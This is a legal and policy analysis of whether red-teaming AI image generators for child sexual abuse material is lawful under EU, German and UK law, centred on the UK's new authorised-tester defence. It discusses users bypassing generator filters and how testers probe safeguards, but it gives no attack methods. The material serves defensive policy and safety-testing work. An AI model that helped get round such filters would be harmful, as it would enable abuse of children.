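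A red-teamer who tries to make a system generate CSAM is using it for that purpose, so the exception in point (bb) matters. The phrase "without right" comes from the 2011 directive, which requires member states to punish such conduct only when a person has no right to engage in it. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that the phrase allows, but does not require, states to provide a defence for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose.

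The recitals include testing in this exception. Under them, the ban should not prevent the use of a system where a national defence applies, for example in "legitimate" red-teaming and evaluation to check whether the system complies with the ban. A provider could cite this passage in court as a sign of what the legislators intended. But a recital cannot create a defence that national law lacks, and the passage doesn't define which tests are legitimate. It also concerns the AI Act's ban, and the recitals separately preserve prosecution under other laws, including criminal law.

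Under the AI Act, a provider is expected to show that its safeguards work, but the criminal law of the country where its testers work may forbid the most direct way of doing so. A company with staff in several member states would have to check each country's law. Where the law offers no defence for such testing, the company can still offer evidence from lawful tests, such as text-only tests of its prompt filter and tests on consenting adults.

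The EU is also replacing the 2011 directive. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the new version on 22 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026). The agreement was provisional, and The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* reported that both institutions still had to approve it formally. Member states would then need to put the directive into effect through national laws, so it could not protect testers immediately even if it contained a suitable defence.

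The agreed changes mainly extend criminal liability. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) supports new offences of designing, adapting, distributing and supplying AI systems for making CSAM. These offences are aimed at people who build tools for abuse, but a researcher who adapts a model to test how easily others could misuse it would want to know whether there is a research exception. EUbusiness's *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* reports a clear exemption for hotlines. That exemption protects organisations that take reports from the public, so it does not cover a company testing its own generator.

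### When a German provider is liable

The AI Act regulates what companies put on the market, but whether someone at the company could go to prison depends on national criminal law. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines this question for Germany. Two public prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars independently analysed a set of invented cases, then resolved their disagreements in discussion with computer scientists.

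In the basic case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately generates realistic CSAM. The user is the main offender, but the person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting by supplying it. German criminal law punishes only individuals, so at a company that person would be its legal representative, not usually the developers.

Liability then depends on intent. These offences require a deliberate act, so carelessness isn't enough. It can be enough that the provider foresaw that someone might make CSAM and accepted that possibility, even if it didn't want it to happen. Prosecutors could infer both from the provider's choices.

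| Provider's choice or situation | Effect on liability |
|---|---|
| State-of-the-art moderation | Aiding and abetting is unlikely if the remaining risk is tolerable under criminal law |
| Weak or no moderation | May show that the provider accepted the risk |
| Terms of use that forbid CSAM | No protection, and possible evidence that the provider foresaw the risk |
| Nudity as a stated purpose | Helps to prove intent if people misuse the model |
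| Storing users' images | No automatic liability, but the provider must act without delay after learning of CSAM |
| A function for sharing images | Knowingly allowing people to share CSAM may be aiding its distribution |
| Servers outside Germany | No guarantee against prosecution in Germany |

A downloadable model's safeguards have to be state of the art when the user downloads it, which may be long after its release. A hosted service's safeguards have to meet that standard at every request. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore recommend hosted services over downloads, because a provider can update a hosted service or shut it down. But hosting also gives the provider more opportunity to learn of misuse, and therefore more responsibility to act.

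Suppose a company runs an image editor with up-to-date filters, and a user bypasses them to make an illegal image. If the company removes the image and repairs the filter as soon as it finds out, its managers have a good defence against a charge of aiding and abetting. If they read reports of CSAM for two weeks and leave the feature running, a prosecutor can argue that they accepted further offences. Press coverage and user complaints could help prove that the managers knew.

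The same reasoning affects the decision to test. After a failed test, the provider knows that its model can produce CSAM, so releasing it without a repair would put its managers at legal risk. Declining to test is also risky, because Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that technically experienced people can hardly claim to trust that nobody will misuse such a model. They recommend red-teaming as a safeguard but do not discuss whether it is lawful. They treat the person who intentionally requests the image as the main offender, and a red-teamer intentionally requests such images, so a German company would need to establish that its tester has a defence before following the recommendation.

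The study interprets the law rather than reporting decided cases, and other German lawyers may disagree with it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against a provider of generative AI, but they recall an early internet case from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but legislation did not settle the position of internet providers until 2007.

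## United Kingdom: a defence for authorised testers

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to authorise people to test AI systems and give them a defence if a test produces illegal images. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but the government still has to create the defence through regulations, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Until it does, British testers have to rely on older defences that Parliament wrote for other purposes.

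### The offences a tester risks

The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing it. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers simple possession. Parliament extended the 1978 Act to pseudo-photographs in 1994, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it gives, even if some of the person's physical features are adult, so a tester can't argue that an invented person has no age.

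Some images that don't look like photographs, such as certain drawings, fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess "prohibited images" of children. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer at BCL Solicitors, told Mondaq that AI images increasingly fall between obviously artificial and photorealistic, so it may be unclear which offence applies. A tester can't know in advance how realistic an image will look, so a useful defence has to cover both offences.

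The 2026 Act adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse (CSA) images or to help someone create them. It can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a small adaptor file could count as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years. In Scotland, the offence covers tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs but not tools for making other prohibited images.

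The UK government's factsheet on these measures, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders sell the models they adapt for abuse. The abuse images were already illegal, but the models were not. The IWF had found a web page linking to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

An ordinary commercial generator should fall outside this offence, because its developer didn't make it for that use. The government assures AI developers in the factsheet that the offence won't criminalise them. But the factsheet isn't law, and the offence's wording could cover some testers. A researcher who adapts a model to test how easily an offender could do so has arguably made a CSA image-generator. An organisation that keeps abusive models to study them possesses CSA image-generators, whatever its reasons.

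The Act also has an exemption for websites that host other people's files. A host commits no offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file, or disables access to it, once it finds out. This partly settles what a model-sharing platform should do when an audit flags an adaptor, but staff who want to copy or run the file to study it would need another defence.

### Why the existing defences left developers unsure

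The 1978 Act has a defence for someone who makes an image because it is necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company could argue that testing a safeguard prevents crime, since offenders will otherwise find the weakness first. A prosecutor could reply that the company was developing a product, and that it didn't need an illegal image because it could have used a text-only test or lawful proxies. The employee who made the image would have to prove the defence in court after being charged.

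A person charged with possessing or showing an image can also argue that they had a legitimate reason. This defence might cover someone who keeps the log of a test, but it doesn't apply to making an image.

The new image-generator offence has its own crime-prevention defence. It doesn't require the act to have been "necessary", so a tester may find it easier to prove. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who helps Ofcom with its online safety work. None of these clearly covers a company that tests its own product on its own initiative.

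Even the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) works under an agreement with prosecutors. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), it warned that people testing AI products could commit an offence if they accidentally created criminal images.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains why ministers wanted the new power. In it, the Home Office described companies as "legally blocked, or [facing] significant legal risk". The government went further in its press release, claiming that developers can't carry out safety testing. The memorandum is more accurate, because developers do run lawful tests, and a court might accept a crime-prevention defence for a direct test. But few companies would ask an employee to make illegal images when that defence might fail.

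### From clause 63 to the Act

The bill that became the Act already contained a narrower testing power, in clause 63(5) to (8). On 12 November 2025, the government tabled two new clauses to replace it.

| | Original clause 63 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Investigating CSA image-generators | Also testing whether any technology may be used to create prohibited material |
| Material covered | CSAM | Also extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images and guidance on abusing children |
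| Who may test | The Secretary of State or a person specified in regulations | Anyone the Secretary of State authorises |

The broader purpose matters most to commercial developers, because a power to investigate purpose-built abuse models might not have covered tests of an ordinary generator. The last change lets the government add a tester without passing new regulations. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the amendments in the House of Lords, wrote in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that testers would also be able to check for other forms of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming.

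Ministers presented the change as a way to stop people from making abuse images. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said the laws would "ensure AI systems can be made safe at the source". Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, said they would mean that "legitimate AI tools cannot be manipulated into creating vile material".

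Both ministers promised more than a test can deliver. A test may miss some weaknesses, and the company still has to repair the ones it finds. Testing also can't fix copies of an open-source model that people have already downloaded. The developer of such a model would benefit most from testing before release, while it can still change the model for every user.

The government supported its case with IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. A report refers to a web page, which may contain one image or many. According to the notes to the press release, the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The figures therefore support the government's concern about severity better than its headline about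 volume.

The Lords debated the amendments in committee on 27 November. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Hanson argued that the defence would help companies understand what their models can do, find weaknesses and remove harmful outputs. He promised strict safeguards and said that the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice wanted the defence to apply in their jurisdictions too.

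Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, welcomed the bill's measures but asked how easily the government could keep them up to date as technology changed. The amendments partly address her question, because ministers can change both the testing conditions and the list of offences without a new Act. The bill received Royal Assent and became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF.

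### What the regulations can allow

The power covers "technology testing activities", meaning anything done in the course of a test, or in connection with it, for either of these purposes:

- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material;
- testing whether someone may be able to use a technology to create it.

An analyst examining a suspicious adaptor would have the first purpose, and a company testing its own commercial generator would have the second. "Prohibited material" is anything that can give rise to an offence listed in section 112.

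For England and Wales, the list includes making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, possessing prohibited images, and the new image-generator offence. It also includes offences involving extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and written guidance on abusing children. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists.

The defence's coverage of intimate images matters for tests that use photographs of adults. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. A company that tests its image editor on photographs of consenting staff doesn't need the testing defence for that offence. It might need the defence if the people in the photographs hadn't agreed, though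 their consent would still matter ethically.

Section 112 has at least one gap that could affect minor-detection tests. Its list of offences leaves out one created elsewhere in the Act, which covers possessing or publishing certain realistic pornography in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16. A generated picture of an adult playing a schoolchild could meet that definition, and a test of a safeguard's age judgement might produce one. The offence does have its own defence for people with a legitimate reason. It wasn't yet in force in the August 2026 copy of the Act, so ministers could add it to the list before it takes effect.

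The definition of testing also concerns whether a technology can create illegal material, not whether it can detect it. A test of a complete image service with all its filters switched on clearly fits. It is less clear whether the defence could protect a company that runs a separate classifier on existing CSAM, because the classifier creates nothing, or one that trains a better classifier on the images from an earlier test. Either activity might count as something done "in connection with" a test, but the regulations should settle the question.

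Ministers can set and change the conditions of an authorisation, and can suspend or withdraw it. They can charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme, which the Home Office says would include approving testers and monitoring their compliance. The regulations may also make it an offence to break the conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty.

The Home Office wants that option in case a tester seriously disregards the safety conditions. A fine is light compared with the penalties for CSAM offences. But if the government makes the defence depend on following the conditions, a tester who broke them could also face prosecution for the CSAM offence itself.

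### Before the first test

In the invented example from London, a tester made 200 attempts without special permission and the company's generator produced ten illegal images. To repeat the test with the new defence, the company would need several things in place:

1. The government would have to draft regulations, consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers, and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament.
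2. The company would have to obtain an authorisation and pay any fee. A company is legally a person, so the authorisation should make clear whether it also protects employees and contractors.
3. The company would have to meet the conditions. The government said it would bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards for sensitive data, leaks and researchers' wellbeing.
4. The company would need a written test plan that fits the legal definition and takes account of every offence the test might involve.

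The conditions might require an isolated computer, a limited number of named staff, a cap on the number of images and a date for destroying them, although the Act itself prescribes none of these. Even with an authorisation, the company would need to consider each step separately.

| Step | UK offence | Could the regulations give a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| The generator produces ten illegal photorealistic images | Making pseudo-photographs | Yes |
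| The company keeps them in a log | Possession | Yes |
| The tester shows them to a colleague in London | Showing | Yes, but the authorisation should cover both people |
| An engineer trains a classifier on them | Possession, and making if the process copies the images | Unclear |
| The tester sends them to a colleague in California | Distribution | Yes for the UK offence, but not for any American offence |

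A company that runs the test before all this is in place also risks prosecution. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes an organisation criminally liable if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The company could therefore be prosecuted if its head of safety took part in an unauthorised test.

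### The position in December 2026

Searches of public sources found no draft regulations, consultation or authorised tester by December 2026. The Home Office may have begun work that it hasn't publicised. But the power doesn't protect anyone until it is used, so developers remain in much the same legal position as before the Act.

The image-generator offence was also not in force in the official copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* dated 25 August 2026. Under the general rule in section 255, it starts on a day that the Secretary of State chooses. In October, the Free Press Journal reported that the government had already made it illegal to adapt a model to create CSAM. An order made after 25 August could have brought the offence into force, but the article doesn't mention one.

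If the image-generator offence takes effect before the testing regulations, a charity or university that studies abusive models may have only the crime-prevention defence in the meantime. Ministers could avoid this gap by bringing both into effect on the same day.

It is also unclear who will be able to test. The UK government named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and the Home Office confirmed that ministers could authorise officials. The AI Security Institute, a government body, already has access to some advanced models before release, according to ITPro's *Reports*, so it would be a natural candidate, although the November 2025 announcement doesn't mention it. The IWF has more experience of judging CSAM, while a developer knows its own system best, so a joint test might be better than one by any of them alone.

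### Whether testing should be compulsory

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the proposal but objected that companies could choose not to use it. The charity's policy manager, Rani Govender, said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) that "to make a real difference for children, this cannot be optional". She called for a duty on AI developers to use the provision.

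Section 111 permits tests but does not require them, and the same is true of the safe harbour proposed in the United States. Requiring every developer to try to generate CSAM would create more illegal images and oblige companies without secure facilities or trained staff to handle them. Parliament could instead require developers to submit their systems to an authorised body, which would make testing compulsory while keeping the images with a few specialists.

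The government has taken a different route to compulsory safeguards, through the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers search services and services where users share material with one another, so it leaves out many standalone chatbots. Ministers announced on 16 February 2026 that they would close this gap, after Ofcom opened an investigation into a chatbot used to make sexual images.

Section 248 now lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services, including those based abroad, and give Ofcom powers to enforce them. Ministers have to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first. If the new duties required companies to assess the risk that their generators produce CSAM, a direct test would provide useful evidence. Companies might still be able to comply by using other evidence, so these duties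 wouldn't necessarily give the NSPCC what it wants.

For images of adults, the law already gives some developers a reason to test. Since 29 June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. A developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to make such images without consent, and test results could help to prove this. The offence on CSA image-generators has no equivalent defence. It covers tools made to create abuse images, so the maker of an ordinary generator has less reason to collect test results as evidence.

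In August 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if necessary, although he was discussing AI risks in general. The IWF later repeated its call for binding AI legislation. According to the Free Press Journal, Narayan's position was that "nothing is off the table", but he would judge any proposal by whether it made British people safer.

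Ofcom's latest measures on CSAM would require certain online services to use automated tools to look for previously unknown CSAM, and platforms to ban users who generate or share such material, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. If Parliament approves, the duties should take effect from early 2027. They could help catch an image after someone has made it, but they don't replace testing the generator before release.

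### What the Act leaves to ministers

Parliament left almost all the safeguards for direct tests to the regulations and individual authorisations. The testing provisions set no maximum number of images, no deadline for destroying them and no minimum qualifications for testers. They also don't require anyone to publish the results or the names of authorised testers.

The UK government argues that the conditions are likely to be technical and will need to change as AI develops. It also wants to authorise new testers quickly, so that delays don't leave a gap in testing. These are good reasons to keep details such as storage requirements out of an Act, because Parliament would struggle to update them every time the technology changed.

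Hanson confirmed that both Houses would have to approve the regulations. The Home Office considers this appropriate because the regulations would create a defence to serious offences and might also create new offences. Members can normally accept or reject such regulations but not amend them, so an early public draft is important because child-safety groups and developers could point out problems before the final vote.

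Individual authorisations need no parliamentary approval. The Home Office describes them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". That description is reasonable for deciding which computer a tester may use, but less convincing for deciding whether a particular company may make images that would otherwise be illegal to make. Ministers could publish who holds an authorisation, how many images each tester made and whether the tester destroyed them, without losing their flexibility.

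### Foreign companies and servers

A British defence can't protect anyone from prosecution under another country's law. An American company could run an authorised test at its London office, but staff who handled the same images in California would still be subject to US law. The generator's location matters too, because a tester in London who uses a system hosted in California creates the illegal image on an American server.

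The company would probably need to install the complete system, including its filters, on computers in the United Kingdom. The test team could send engineers in the United States the number of failures and a written description, but not the images. The engineers would have to fix the safeguard without seeing the images it missed, as Thorn's engineers sometimes do when their partners hold the illegal material.

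Moving a test abroad wouldn't necessarily help a British company either, because the image-generator offence will also apply to what UK-incorporated companies and British nationals do abroad. A company planning a test in several countries would therefore need legal advice in each.

The Home Office's memorandum doesn't discuss these problems. The UK couldn't solve them alone, but it could reduce them by authorising a British organisation to test foreign companies' systems on British computers. Companies that offer a model only as a hosted service would need to let an outside organisation run it under strict security, which some may refuse.

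### Illegal images made in lawful tests

An authorisation would make the tester's conduct lawful, but the images would still exist and could leak. The government says that experts will help design safeguards against leaks and that testers will work under strict conditions. Secure storage reduces the risk of a leak, but producing fewer images reduces that risk and also means there are fewer that staff may have to see.

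The number of illegal images could be large if companies tried to measure miss rates precisely. OpenAI used 685 forbidden pictures to measure its filters in the standard mode of Images 2.0. If 20 companies each made that many illegal images of children once a year, the total would be 13,700. The IWF counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The test images would be in secure facilities and not on the open internet, but ministers would find it hard to defend a safety programme that produced so many.

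The tester could keep the total much lower by stopping as soon as an illegal image got past every filter, then having the company repair the safeguard before starting again. A run of 299 independent attempts without such a failure would put the failure rate at about 1% or less, with 95% confidence. The test could still create illegal images that the output classifier blocked. If the model produced an illegal image in 5% of attempts, 299 attempts would create about 15.

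Even if the classifier caught all 15 of those images, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. Ministers would therefore have to decide whether a test must show only that the whole service rarely fails, or also measure how well each filter works, which would require more illegal images.

Ministers could also require testers to start with lawful tests. If a company's prompt filter fails a text-only test, or its age estimator misses children in ordinary photographs, the company has no need to create illegal images until it has fixed that fault. For an uploaded or adapted model, an audit that generates no images could help authorised testers decide which files to examine further.
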